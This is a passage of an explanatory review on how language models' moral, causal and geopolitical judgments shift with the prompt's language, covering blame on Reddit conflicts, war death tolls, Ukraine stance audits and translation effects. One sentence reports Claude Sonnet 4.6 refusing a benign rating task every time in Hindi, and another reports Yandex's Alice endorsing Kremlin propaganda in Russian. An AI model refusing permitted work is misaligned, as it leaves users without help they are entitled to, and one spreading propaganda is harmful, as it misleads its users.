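The models' explanations looked more alike across languages than their verdicts did. Farid and colleagues had another model label the ethical theories and stages of reasoning in each explanation from Qwen3.5-27B, the best-performing model. In five of the six languages, the most common theory was utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences for everyone's wellbeing. It received between 38% and 56% of the weight. In Hindi, the most common theory was deontology, which judges actions by duties and rules. The stages of reasoning were similar in all six languages. The model usually identified the problem and applied an ethical principle, and it rarely suggested consulting anyone. A human expert who labelled 40 of the English and Hindi explanations mostly agreed with the automatic labels.

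Part of the reason is that these categories are broad. Two explanations can both be based on consequences and still reach opposite verdicts because they differ on how serious one consequence is. A count of theories or stages would not show this difference. In the example about the trainer, the Russian and Arabic explanations both focused on the trainer's effectiveness, but the Russian one accepted the excuse and the Arabic one rejected it.

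The study's design also made the explanations more similar, because many of the prompts told the model which ethical theory to use. The Hindi prompt for the utilitarian questions, for example, asked it to act as an expert in utilitarian ethics and choose the action with the best overall welfare. The explanations also came from one strong model, Qwen3.5-27B, but the figures for disagreement between verdicts combined all 13 models, including some that barely functioned in Hindi. Comparing the explanations with Qwen3.5-27B's own verdicts would be a fairer measure of how far the two diverge.

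The Ghent results support a more limited version of the claim. Li and colleagues used regressions to estimate how considerations such as harm, loyalty and authority affected each model's verdicts. The order of importance of these considerations stayed much the same in all four language conditions, and most of the change was in how readily each model blamed anyone.

### Matching answers to training text

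A model's verdicts could also differ between languages because it repeats judgments from different training texts. Farid and colleagues looked for this in OLMo-2-32B, whose training data is public. They used a search tool to find phrases in the model's answers that appear word for word in that data. They searched 26,382 answers in English, 6,072 in Chinese to the Chinese-origin questions, and 970 in the five other languages to the questions written natively in each.

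About 3% of the words and word pieces in OLMo's English answers belonged to phrases that matched its training data, and the share was similarly low in the other languages. About 86% of the matching text was in the step-by-step reasoning and 1% was in the verdict. Correct and incorrect answers contained equal amounts of matching text. This suggests that OLMo was not generally copying verdicts from its training data. However, the researchers capped the density of matches in the search at 5%, so the search may not have reported heavier copying.

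About 97% of the web pages matched to English answers were in English, and 89% of those matched to Chinese answers were in Chinese. This is partly unavoidable, because a Chinese phrase can only match a page that contains Chinese. The pages also differed in topic, which is more informative. Frequent matches for English answers included a textbook chapter on ethical decisions in management and an online debate about utilitarianism. Frequent matches for Chinese answers included essay-writing services and commentary on video games. Many of the pages matched most often to Arabic answers were English-language blogs about Middle Eastern politics.

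None of this shows that a particular page influenced a verdict. Exact matching finds only shared phrases, and a model can learn a moral attitude from thousands of texts without repeating any of them. OLMo's training data was mostly English, so a model trained on a more balanced mix of languages might draw on them differently.

### A small test of newer models

The models in the Ghent study date from 2025 or earlier. An informal test in March 2026 covered four models that were then among the newest: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the larger Claude Opus 4.6. Each model was prompted in four languages to rate topics from 0 to 100 by how important and positive they are for society, and each question was repeated 20 times.

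The ratings still depended on the language. Prompts in Arabic generally produced lower scores for homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion, and higher scores for religion. Scores for democracy, free speech and gender equality were more stable. Sonnet 4.6 refused to answer all 20 times it was prompted in Hindi, which it didn't do in the other languages. The two larger models varied more between languages than the two smaller ones, but this difference was not statistically significant.

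The test shows that sensitivity to prompt language persisted into early 2026, but it covered few topics and didn't separate input language from reasoning language. It also asked for opinions about topics rather than verdicts about people. A model could rate abortion differently in Arabic and English but still give the same answer in both languages about who caused a traffic accident. Even newer models have since replaced the four tested. Repeating the Ghent experiment on these newer models, with a second English version of every story, would give a much clearer answer about fault.

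## Which states models hold responsible for wars, by language

Many questions about wars have documented answers, so reasonable people can disagree about them less often than about a family quarrel described on Reddit. Samokhodskyi (2026), in *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, points out that the European Court of Human Rights, UN investigators and independent journalists have all documented that Russia is the aggressor in Ukraine. If a model identifies Russia as the aggressor when asked in English but blames Ukraine when asked in Russian, its Russian answer is wrong.

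Each side also writes mostly in its own language. For example, Hebrew accounts of an Israeli airstrike come mostly from Israelis, and Kurdish accounts of a Turkish airstrike mostly from Kurds.

Documents can establish that Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but how much responsibility NATO's expansion bears for the war is a judgment. Researchers have asked models factual questions and questions of judgment like these, and some of the answers change with the prompt language much more than others.

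### Death tolls in the attacker's language

This line of research began with *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT* (Steinert and Kazenwadel, 2025). Steinert and Kazenwadel randomly selected 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds from a database of conflict events. They asked GPT-3.5 how many people each strike had killed, repeating the question 50 times in each side's language.

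GPT-3.5 gave death tolls that were 34% (±11 points) lower in Hebrew than in Arabic and 33% (±12 points) lower in Turkish than in Kurdish. It was also more likely to deny that a strike had happened, or to describe a different event, when asked in the attacker's language. Counting those answers as zero deaths would widen the gap to more than 50%.

Some answers described the wrong event and swapped attacker and victim, so a reader who trusted them would blame the wrong side. When asked in Turkish about Turkish strikes, GPT-3.5 often reported 13 dead Turkish soldiers in a cave. This seems to be a garbled account of the abduction and killing of 13 Turkish citizens by the PKK, a Kurdish armed group.

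Steinert and Kazenwadel also asked more open-ended questions about what had happened in the Israeli strikes. The Arabic answers mentioned killed children six times as often as the Hebrew ones, while the Hebrew answers used the word "terrorist" more than six times as often as the Arabic ones.

GPT-3.5's death tolls for the Israeli strikes were too high in both Arabic and Hebrew, judging by the database, whose counts matched those in Arabic news reports. The researchers suspect that the model confused ordinary strikes with more famous and deadlier ones. Among answers that gave a number, the Hebrew ones were probably closer to the truth on average because they were lower, not because the model's information was better in Hebrew.

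A smaller check with GPT-4, on ten strikes from each conflict, showed differences in the same direction. Both models are now old. A current chatbot that searches the web might avoid this kind of error by looking up the strike, if someone has reported the death toll. For the Turkish strikes, Steinert and Kazenwadel found a Turkish news report with a death toll in only one of 50 cases.

### Which side is justified

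Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models directly about right and wrong on 24 political issues. Seven of the issues were disputes between countries with different languages, so the researchers translated those questions into both countries' languages. Two small models couldn't answer the translated questions. The other seven reversed their verdicts between the two languages in 36.7% of cases, apparently 18 of 49. GPT-4o-mini, for example, sided with Greece over the Aegean islands when asked in Greek and with Türkiye when asked in Turkish.

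Some of these reversals may have little to do with language. Eight of the nine models gave inconsistent answers about Kashmir when the researchers merely reworded the English question. Only the two small models gave inconsistent answers when the researchers reworded the question of who was justified in the war in Ukraine. None of the seven models tested in translation changed its verdict that Ukraine was justified.

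This looks like good evidence that prompt language has little effect on the verdict in a well-documented case, but a translation problem makes the stable Russian verdict harder to interpret. The Russian question printed in the paper asks roughly which side "came forward" in the conflict, and has no word for "justified". The Ukrainian version asks the intended question. Each question had three wordings, so the problem may have affected only one of them.

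### The war in Ukraine in 112 languages

A model could favour Ukraine in every language, but more strongly in some than in others. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) measures this variation by having GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate their agreement with 20 statements about the war, ten times in each of 112 languages. This produced 67,200 ratings, all collected in September 2026.

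The statements form ten pairs, each with a pro-Russian and a pro-Ukrainian version. One pair is directly about responsibility. It asks whether NATO's expansion bears "substantial responsibility" for the outbreak of the full-scale war, and whether Russia's expansionist foreign policy does. Other pairs cover justification, sanctions, Crimea and the terms of a peace. For each language, Chupilkin calculated

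balance = average agreement with pro-Russian statements − average agreement with pro-Ukrainian statements

on a scale from −100 to 100. A model that agreed 15% with the pro-Russian statements and 85% with the pro-Ukrainian ones would score −70.

| Prompt language | Balance |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.5 |
| Swedish | −53.9 |
| Russian | −45.0 |
| Mandarin Chinese | −42.7 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.3 |

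The models favoured Ukraine in every language. Ukrainian had the most pro-Ukrainian score of all 112 languages, but Russian did not have the least, even among the languages in the table. When Chupilkin matched countries to their official languages, the average country scored −47.9. The Ukrainian score was about 23 points more pro-Ukrainian than that average, while the Russian score was only 3 points from it. The 25-point gap between the two languages therefore reflects unusually strong support for Ukraine in Ukrainian much more than weaker support in Russian.

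Countries' scores also followed real political divisions. Scores leaned more towards Russia where more people told pollsters they viewed Russia favourably (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries) and where governments supported Ukraine less in UN votes (0.38 across 183). Among 41 donors, countries that had given more aid relative to the size of their economies had more pro-Ukrainian scores (−0.71). All three models showed these patterns.

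Part of the variation may come from poor comprehension, which Chupilkin didn't test. A model that only half understands a statement in Sango might give it a middling rating, which would pull the balance towards zero and look like a shift towards Russia on this scale. Many countries with low-resource official languages are in Africa, where several governments have abstained in UN votes on the war, so weak language skills could produce some of the correlation with voting. The correlation with aid is harder to explain this way, because most donors are rich countries whose languages have plenty of training text.

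Translation may matter too, since software both produced and checked the translated statements. The balance combines all ten pairs, including the one on responsibility. Dropping any one pair hardly changed the ranking of countries, but this doesn't show how far the responsibility pair moved by itself.

### Six chatbots and seven questions

A much smaller test found a starker difference. In January 2026, Samokhodskyi's project Policy Genome published results from asking six chatbots seven questions in English, Ukrainian and Russian. The questions were based on Russian disinformation narratives, such as the claim that Ukraine staged the massacre of civilians in the town of Bucha. The figures come from Samokhodskyi, who ran the test.

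Alice, an assistant made by the Russian company Yandex, endorsed Kremlin propaganda in six of its seven Russian answers (86%) and refused no questions. In English, it refused six of the seven questions. Samokhodskyi reports in *I tested Russia's AI* that when a user asks in Russian who started the war, Alice replies that Ukraine did, with Western backing. In Ukrainian, Alice mostly either refused to answer or gave pro-Kremlin answers, according to Nilsson-Julien in *Russia's war in Ukraine*.

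Alice's responses may reflect Yandex's restrictions more than the underlying model's assessment of the war. Samokhodskyi recorded it answering the English question about Bucha accurately, then replacing the answer with a refusal. Something other than the model, probably a filter, evidently removed the accurate answer.

The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek's answers also changed with the language, but less. Two of its seven Russian answers (29%) used Kremlin terms, such as "coup" for Ukraine's Maidan revolution, and another (14%) contained misleading facts. Samokhodskyi describes its English and Ukrainian answers as entirely accurate, whereas Nilsson-Julien reports that most were fully or partly accurate.

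ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answered 86% to 95% of the questions correctly and never endorsed propaganda outright. These percentages fit totals of 18 to 20 correct answers out of 21 across all three languages, which leaves little room for a large effect of prompt language. With seven questions per language, though, one changed answer would move a chatbot's score in that language by 14 percentage points. Samokhodskyi writes in *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda* that the test does not aim to prove intent or infer causes.

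Samokhodskyi's main criticism of these four is false balance, which appeared in 5% to 19% of their answers. When asked who "provoked" the conflict, Grok answered that this "depends on one's perspective", which Samokhodskyi counts as creating doubt about an established fact. The criticism would be fair if the question were who invaded, but "provoked" invites an answer about earlier causes and grievances. A model could identify Russia as the aggressor without hedging and still treat "provoked" as contentious. Chupilkin's separate statements about motives, responsibility and justification better show which of these a model disputes.

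### A Ukrainian model that did worse in Russian

Training a model on more Ukrainian text might protect it against Russian narratives, if its answers reflect the texts it learned from. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) tested this with four open-weight models: Google's Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, and three versions of it that developers had trained further. Two of these versions, Lapa and MamayLM, are for Ukrainian speakers, and the third, Saiga, is for Russian speakers.

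Each model read two opposing positions on ten topics, including Bucha, Crimea and whether Ukrainians are a separate people. It then divided 100% between the position that Kamińska and Klynina consider factual and the Russian narrative. When a detailed prompt in Russian asked the models to weigh the historical evidence, they gave the factual position these average scores:

| Model | Average for the factual position, in Russian |
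|---|---|
| Lapa (Ukrainian) | 50.5% |
| Gemma 3 (the original) | 70% |
| MamayLM (Ukrainian) | 77.5% |
| Saiga (Russian) | 78% |

Saiga, the Russian-oriented model, resisted the Russian narratives best, and Lapa, one of the Ukrainian models, resisted them worst. On the claim that Ukraine has a Nazi regime, Saiga gave the factual position 95% and Lapa gave it 30%. Their explanations listed mostly the same facts, but Saiga labelled the Russian claims as propaganda while Lapa treated them as legitimate counterarguments. Kamińska and Klynina suggest that Lapa's additional training may have included little political material, but they didn't examine the training text.

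The researchers also conclude that Lapa moved further from the factual position as the prompt changed from English to Ukrainian to Russian. Lapa scored 9.5 points below the four-model average in English, 12 below in Ukrainian and 18.5 below in Russian. But that average was calculated separately for each language, so Lapa could have fallen further behind because the other models did better in Russian. Lapa's own scores in each language would show whether it moved further from the factual position.

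The format of the question sometimes mattered at least as much as its language. In Russian, Gemma gave 35% to the view that Ukrainians are a distinct nation when the prompt asked for a detailed analysis, and 75% when it asked for a short answer. The 35% contradicted the analysis itself, which had concluded that the evidence for a distinct nation was stronger.

Answers about specific, heavily documented events were steadier. All four models gave 75% to the factual position on the annexation of Crimea in the detailed Russian test, and even Lapa never fell below 60% on Bucha. Alali and colleagues also found stable verdicts on Ukraine, but ten topics are too few to establish a rule.

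### "Forces committed" and "violations occurred"

A model can also blame a state less without changing its verdict, by leaving the state out of the sentence. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) checked for this as part of a test of seven open-weight models, using pairs of prompts that describe the same invented war crime with the two countries' roles swapped. For example, Russian forces bomb an apartment building and kill 106 Ukrainian civilians in one prompt, and Ukrainian forces do the same to Russian civilians in the other. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, then compared the two answers in each pair.

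One of its five scores, for attribution, measures how differently the answers assign responsibility, from 0 (no difference) to 3 (a significant difference). The instructions give the example of "Forces committed" versus "Violations occurred". "Violations occurred" resembles a non-agentive description, but not exactly, because "occur" has no transitive use in English (nobody can "occur a violation").

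The attribution score averaged 0.25 points higher for countries in conflict or political tension than for fictional countries and peaceful pairs such as France and Germany. That equals one extra minor difference in every four pairs of answers. So the models assigned responsibility less evenly between real rivals, but the average effect was small.

The score covers explicit statements such as "State X is responsible" as well as grammar, and it can also rise when a model refuses to discuss the crime for only one of the two countries. Abboud and colleagues tested only English, so the score doesn't show whether prompt language has an effect. Their scenarios would be easy to translate, and counting the sentences that name the perpetrator would be a cleaner measure than the broad attribution score.

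*Framing War Across Languages* (2026) examines how Wikipedia's language editions assign power and agency to the two sides of a war, which matters because models learn from Wikipedia. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) changes single words in reports of violence in West Africa and finds that models then classify some events differently. The models' labels were least stable when the added words openly condemned one side's conduct, but they also changed with verbs such as "engaged" and "executed".

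### Two audits that found little difference

Not every comparison across languages has found a large effect. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, examined the sources that ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek cited in answers about the war in Ukraine. It covered 300 answers in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Sources linked to the Russian state appeared in 12 of 60 answers in Spanish and Italian and 9 of 60 in French and German, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

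Slanted questions had a clearer effect. The chatbots cited such sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% for biased ones such as "Why did NATO start the war in Ukraine?", and 24% for questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian claim. But the audit included neither Russian nor Ukrainian, the languages where one would most expect a difference. It also counted citations, and a chatbot can cite a Russian state outlet to reject the outlet's claims.

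Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, tested prompts in languages of the countries involved. They gave four models neutral descriptions of 109 historical events, most of them from conflicts between the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China. Each description came with both countries' accounts, and the model chose one, both or neither. The researchers report that translating the prompts from English into Russian, French and Chinese made only marginal differences overall.

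The totals hide some movement. For the 14 events between the United States and China, the percentages in the paper correspond to these numbers of events:

| Model | Chose the US account: English → Chinese | Chose the Chinese account: English → Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 11 → 8 | 3 → 6 |
| GigaChat-Max | 10 → 7 | 2 → 3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4 → 7 | 3 → 3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 → 6 | 3 → 4 |

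When the prompt was in Chinese, GPT-4o-mini and the Russian model GigaChat shifted towards China's account, as expected if each language favours its own side. The Chinese model Qwen shifted towards the United States' account. Llama called the two accounts equally correct less often, so it chose each country's account more often. With only 14 events, shifts of two or three events are weak evidence in either direction.

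The design may also explain why the models were fairly stable. Salnikov and colleagues put both sides' accounts in the prompt, so the models had the same information in every language. In Steinert and Kazenwadel's study, GPT-3.5 had to rely on what it had learned about the strike.

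## Why a change of language changes the verdict

A model may judge an airstrike differently in Hebrew and Arabic because it learned different things about it from texts in each language. Most of the models that judged family quarrels from Reddit also blamed the narrator less often in Chinese than in English. Different knowledge of the events can't explain that, because the prompt contains the whole story in either language.

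Chinese grammar might lead a model to process causes differently. Chinese texts might more often attribute people's actions to their circumstances. The model might take on a slightly different character in Chinese, or the translator might have changed the story. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of verdicts.

### Grammar and attention to causes

In *Under the Shadow of Babel*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 short chains of cause and effect in matching English and Chinese. One reads "Once toaster heats, bread toasts, then aroma spreads," and a model has to give the final result of the toaster heating. Most of the analysis uses Qwen1.5-1.8B, a small model that handles both languages well.

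The researchers measured how much the model's attention heads drew on each part of the chain:

attention to a token = attention it receives from later tokens / all the attention those later tokens give out

They averaged attention over the tokens in a phrase, so a phrase couldn't score higher just for being long. In Chinese, the cause ("toaster heats") received the most attention and the final effect the least. In English, attention was more even, and the effects received more than the cause.

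Despite these differences in attention, the model got 91.2% of the chains right in Chinese and 91.0% in English. A gap appeared only when the researchers reversed the chains to begin with the final effect. Accuracy then fell to 88.5% in English and about 77% in Chinese. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the cause-first order that is usual in Chinese. Larger versions of Qwen1.5, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, did at least as well on reversed chains as on normal ones in both languages.

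These results don't easily explain verdicts of fault. If more attention to causes led models to put more blame on whoever caused the harm, models should have been harsher in Chinese, but most were more lenient. Attention to causes could also bring out excuses, because the causes of a quarrel include whatever provoked the narrator. But if it can explain both harsher and more lenient verdicts, it doesn't predict which to expect.

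The chains also contain no wrongdoing, and the "bread toasts" example never mentions an agent. The study therefore didn't test whether "she toasted the bread" and "the bread toasted" affect a model differently in the two languages.

One result suggests that language matters less than wording. When the model answered both versions correctly, its activations at the end of a chain were more similar between English and Chinese than between the normal and reversed orders within Chinese. If grammar causes verdicts to change, the difference between languages should disappear when both versions of a story use the same construction.

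### Blaming the person or the situation

People can explain a late arrival by carelessness or by traffic. Cultural psychologists have found that East Asians tend to give more weight to the situation than North Americans when explaining behaviour. A model that had learned this tendency from Chinese texts would produce more situational excuses when prompted in Chinese, which would explain its more lenient verdicts in that language.

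Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, tested GPT-4 and Baidu's ERNIE 3.5 for this and related tendencies. In one test, the models read short stories about people's behaviour and rated how far personality and environment had caused it. They gave more weight to environment in Chinese and more to personality in English. Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, reports that the team ran each test 100 times per language. Lu and Zhang told Dolan that the effects across the study were medium to large by the standards of behavioural science.

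In *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, Sun and Wang (2025) argue that these results don't generalise. They note that Lu and colleagues used only 4 to 12 items per test and didn't release them. Running a test 100 times shows how consistently a model answers those items, but not whether it would answer new ones the same way.

Sun and Wang wrote 30 new stories and gave them to eight newer models, which rated four statements about each story on a seven-point scale. On average, the ratings differed by only 0.02 points between Chinese and English. Three models showed a statistically significant difference. Qwen3's ratings were 0.57 points higher in Chinese, while those of ERNIE 4.5 and GPT-4.1 were about 0.18 points lower.

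This result is weaker evidence against Lu and colleagues than it seems. Sun and Wang's summary of the experiment mentions an instruction to respond as an "average Chinese person". Lu and colleagues had found that a similar instruction made English answers resemble Chinese ones, so it could have hidden the difference Sun and Wang were looking for. But Sun and Wang also ran a version without a role and report no significant change, which partly answers this objection.

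The other problem is averaging the ratings. Some statements attribute the behaviour to personality and others to the situation. Unless Sun and Wang reversed the scale for one kind, a model could shift from blaming the person to blaming the situation and keep the same average rating.

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, avoided this problem by scoring the two kinds of explanation separately. They asked GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 why an employee kept arriving late, 100 times per model and language. The models rated ten possible reasons from 1 to 7:

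| Average rating | Chinese prompt | English prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons to do with the individual | 4.68 | 4.74 |
| Collective or situational reasons | 3.05 | 2.93 |

Both differences match the direction that Lu and colleagues found, but they are tiny and come from a single story. For the individual reasons, the shift came from ERNIE, whose average rose from 4.66 in Chinese to 4.84 in English, while GPT-4o's average hardly changed.

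On other tests, the same models did the opposite of what cultural psychology predicts. For example, they mentioned more objects when describing a picture in English than in Chinese, although East Asians usually mention more of the background. Hu and colleagues suggest that earlier reports of cultural tendencies may reflect "statistical artifacts rather than genuine cultural cognition".

That contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because Lu and Zhang also say that models don't possess culture and only reproduce patterns in their training text. A milder verdict that comes from a statistical pattern is just as real to someone who asks a model about a quarrel. It is more useful to ask whether the pattern is stable enough to predict verdicts in new cases, and the evidence so far suggests that in most models it isn't.

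ERNIE 4.5 may be an exception. It shifted by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale in Hu and colleagues' test, and it also showed the largest drop in blame on the Reddit stories in the Ghent study. But the shift seems too small to explain much of that drop.

### Experience of institutions

"Culture" is also a vague explanation. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Powdthavee (2026) calls it a label for the differences rather than a mechanism that produces them. The paper's more specific proposal is that people who live with corrupt officials and unreliable courts may write more forgivingly about breaking rules, and models may learn this attitude from their texts.

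Powdthavee asked six models to rate how acceptable various actions were in nine languages, including Danish and Bengali. In the first study, the questions stated the institutional issue outright, for example by asking whether it is acceptable to pay an official informally for a permit. Ratings differed no more between languages on these questions than on private matters such as deceiving a friend. A second study added stories that left it unclear how well the institutions worked, and ratings then differed more between languages on institutional matters than on private ones (*d* = 1.1).

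The evidence only partly supports the theory. Powdthavee's main preregistered comparison, between the unclear stories and the explicit ones, narrowly missed statistical significance. Differences between languages clearly followed differences between countries' institutions only when Powdthavee left out Chinese, a decision made after seeing the results.

The differences were also small. For the unclear stories, the standard deviation of the nine languages' average ratings was between 0.04 and 0.34 points on a five-point scale. If the theory is right, language should matter more for a story about a bribe or tax evasion than for one about a candle, because people can judge a spill at dinner without having a view of the courts.

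### Naming a culture in an English prompt

If cultural attitudes cause the shift, mentioning the culture in an English prompt should produce some of it. When Lu and colleagues added "You are an average person born and living in China" to their English prompts, the answers moved towards those the models had given in Chinese.

Sharma and colleagues come closest to testing this for blame. Their main finding is that models blame the narrator of a Reddit conflict more often when the other person is a woman. Changing that person from a man to a woman multiplied the odds that the narrator was blamed by 2.7 to 9.2, depending on the model. The researchers then gave the models 766 of the conflicts with English instructions to take on one of 19 cultural personas. The instructions either specified only the culture or also made the persona a man or a woman.

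Naming a culture left a strong gender bias in place. In all 57 combinations of culture and instruction, each of the three models that could be analysed still blamed the narrator more when the other person was a woman. The size of the effect had no clear relation to how equal men and women are in the country concerned.

Naming a culture could still affect blame. A model could blame fewer narrators when it plays a Chinese person and still be harsher when the other person is a woman. Researchers could test this by comparing how often a model blames the narrator with a Chinese persona in English, no persona in English, and no persona in Chinese. Sharma and colleagues also warn that adopting a national persona is not the same as reasoning as people in that country do.

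### The character of the assistant

Alignment training teaches a model to respond as a particular character, usually a helpful and polite assistant. If this character differs between languages, the verdicts might too. A supportive assistant may excuse a narrator whom a stricter one would blame.

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, looked for such differences inside Qwen3-32B, using English and 30 other languages. They did the following in each language:

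1. They gave the model 30 roles, such as an alien, a soldier or a doctor, and had it answer 50 questions in each role. One question asks what to do when facing a moral dilemma at work.
2. They kept the answers in which the model fully played the role and averaged its activations over them.
3. They asked the same questions without giving the model a role, and averaged those activations too.
4. They subtracted the role-playing average from the no-role average.

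The result is a list of numbers that represents the direction from playing a role to being the ordinary assistant. Both averages come from the same language, so the subtraction should remove much of what is simply due to using Swahili or Spanish. Yoo and colleagues then compared each language's direction, *a*, with the English one, *b*:

cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

This is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

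| Compared with English | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| English, measured again | 0.969 |
| Spanish | 0.911 |
| Average of the 30 other languages | 0.743 |
| Chinese | 0.621 |
| Swahili | 0.378 |

Two measurements of the Swahili direction had a similarity of 0.886, so random variation explains little of its distance from the English direction. Languages with less text on the web generally had directions further from the English one. The directions still had something in common, as the word most closely linked to the direction was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 languages.

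Chinese is an exception to the trend. Its direction was further from the English one than that of any other high-resource language, which matters because many studies of verdicts compare Chinese with English. Yoo and colleagues suggest that Qwen's Chinese developers may have trained it to follow stricter rules on political topics in Chinese, making rule-following a larger part of the model's character in that language. They could not check this because they had no access to the training data. If they are right, English and Chinese could differ more in Qwen than in a model trained elsewhere.

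A different direction doesn't necessarily mean a different character in the everyday sense. The model fully played its role in 82% of answers in high-resource languages but only 38% in low-resource ones, so some directions are based on far fewer answers. The trends held when the researchers included all the answers. However, software translated all the roles and questions, and no native speaker checked the translations.

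The study found that the directions affect behaviour, at least slightly. When the researchers pushed the model's activations away from the assistant, the model gave harmful help 2.1 percentage points more often with the language's own direction than with the English one. The researchers didn't ask the model to blame anyone.

If the assistant's character changes verdicts, Spanish verdicts should be close to English ones, Chinese verdicts further away and Swahili verdicts further still. The available figures support this only weakly. In Farid and colleagues' study, English verdicts differed from Chinese ones only slightly more often than from Spanish ones. That increase is small given the large drop in similarity, although the two studies used different models.

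### When the translator changes the story

A Spanish translator can render "she toppled the candle" as *volcó la vela*, which keeps the agentive form. But if the story makes clear that it was an accident, *se le cayó la vela* may sound more natural. This form is non-agentive and presents the fall as something unintended that happened to her. If a model then blames her less, the cause may be the change in wording rather than the change to Spanish, since a similar rewording of the English sentence might have had the same effect.

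Human interpreters have made the reverse change, with serious consequences. BBC Science Focus' *Translation errors in police interviews could send innocent people to jail* describes a US murder interview from Filipović's research. The Spanish-speaking suspect said *se me cayó en las gradas*, which describes the victim falling on the steps without presenting the suspect as the agent. The interpreter told the police "I dropped her on the steps." When the officer asked where, the interpreter asked in Spanish "Where did you throw her?", and the suspect answered "Here".

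The slides for NMTIA's *Language and Culture as Sources of Inequality in US Police Interrogations* (2026) contain another exchange on the same point. The officer asked whether the suspect had dropped her or she had fallen. The interpreter translated this as a choice between throwing and falling. The suspect chose falling, with *sí, se me cayó*, but the interpreter reported "Yes, I dropped her", which the slides call an "inadvertent confession".

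Interpreters can't always avoid the problem by being more literal. In *Translating accurately or sounding natural?*, Hijazo-Gascón describes Spanish–English police interviews in California, where a faithful version may sound unnatural and an idiomatic one may add or leave out information. Experimenters face the same choice, because no single translation keeps both the grammar and the implications the same. *Volcó la vela* matches the English grammar, but a Spanish reader who expected *se* for an accident might suspect that she knocked the candle over on purpose.

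Translating a prompt back into its original language can catch some changes of meaning. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* used this check on English and Chinese prompts that asked seven models to rate humans and AI. In English, the models rated humans higher than AI on emotional perceptiveness, and in Chinese they rated them about equally. But the Chinese phrase for "emotionally perceptive" was closer to "considerate", so the difference may have come from the wording. A smaller difference remained for intrinsic worth, whose translation had passed the check.

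Accidental changes of wording should make some verdicts harsher and others more lenient. This fits what Li and colleagues found when they changed only the language of the story, since most of the changes in verdict cancelled out. Rewording can't explain their other result, that reasoning in Chinese mostly made verdicts more lenient, because the model read exactly the same story. Unlike accidental rewording, a translator's consistent habit could shift verdicts in one direction. If translators usually turn "she toppled the candle" into *se le cayó la vela*, accidents in the study will generally look more excusable in Spanish.

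### Crossing language with grammar

To separate these causes, an experiment needs agentive and non-agentive versions of the same accident in each language:

| | Agentive | Non-agentive |
|---|---|---|
| English | she toppled the candle | the candle toppled |
| Spanish | volcó la vela | se volcó la vela |

Searches found studies that varied the language of prompts to language models, but none of them controlled whether the descriptions were agentive. Basu and Chakraborty varied the grammar of a description, but only between active and passive, and only in English.

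Let *B* be the average blame rating for one version, with EN for English, ES for Spanish, A for agentive and N for non-agentive. Then

grammar effect = ½ × ( [*B*(EN, A) − *B*(EN, N)] + [*B*(ES, A) − *B*(ES, N)] )

language effect = ½ × ( [*B*(EN, A) − *B*(ES, A)] + [*B*(EN, N) − *B*(ES, N)] )

The invented ratings below show what each cause would produce if it acted alone, on a scale from 1 to 7:

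| Cause | English, agentive | English, non-agentive | Spanish, agentive | Spanish, non-agentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 4.8 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Grammar, judged by what is usual in the language | 4.8 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| Culture or character | 4.4 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

In the top row, the grammar effect is 0.8 and the language effect is zero. A researcher who compared only "she toppled the candle" with *se volcó la vela* would see blame fall from 4.8 to 4.0 and could wrongly attribute the drop to Spanish. Spanish speakers usually describe accidents with *se*, so a model might treat *volcó la vela* as a hint of intent. The middle row illustrates this case, in which the gap between the two Spanish versions is wider than the gap between the English ones.

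Spanish cultural attitudes and a difference in the assistant's character would produce the same pattern in these four conditions, so telling them apart takes more tests. One is to set the English story in Madrid. If cultural attitudes lower the blame ratings in Spanish, the new setting should lower them in English too, but it should have no effect if the cause is the assistant's character, because the prompt is still in English. Changing the setting is better than telling the model to answer as a Spaniard, since playing any role could move it away from its usual character. Another test is to shift the model's activations towards the English assistant direction during a Spanish prompt. If character is the cause, the Spanish ratings should move closer to the English ones.

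Each condition needs several versions written by native speakers, because quirks of wording would not produce a consistent pattern across them. The experiment also needs many different accidents, since asking a model about the same one a thousand times doesn't show whether the result applies to others.

Tonković and colleagues in effect ran the four-way comparison on people, using the restaurant fire story in English and Croatian. The wording affected Americans' blame ratings much more than Croatians'. This is the opposite of what the middle row of the table would predict, because Croatian also marks the non-agentive version with *se*. But the two groups differed in nationality and age as well as language. A single model can judge all four versions in separate conversations, without these group differences. Posavec's thirteen newer Croatian stories would only need English versions to be used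 in the same test.

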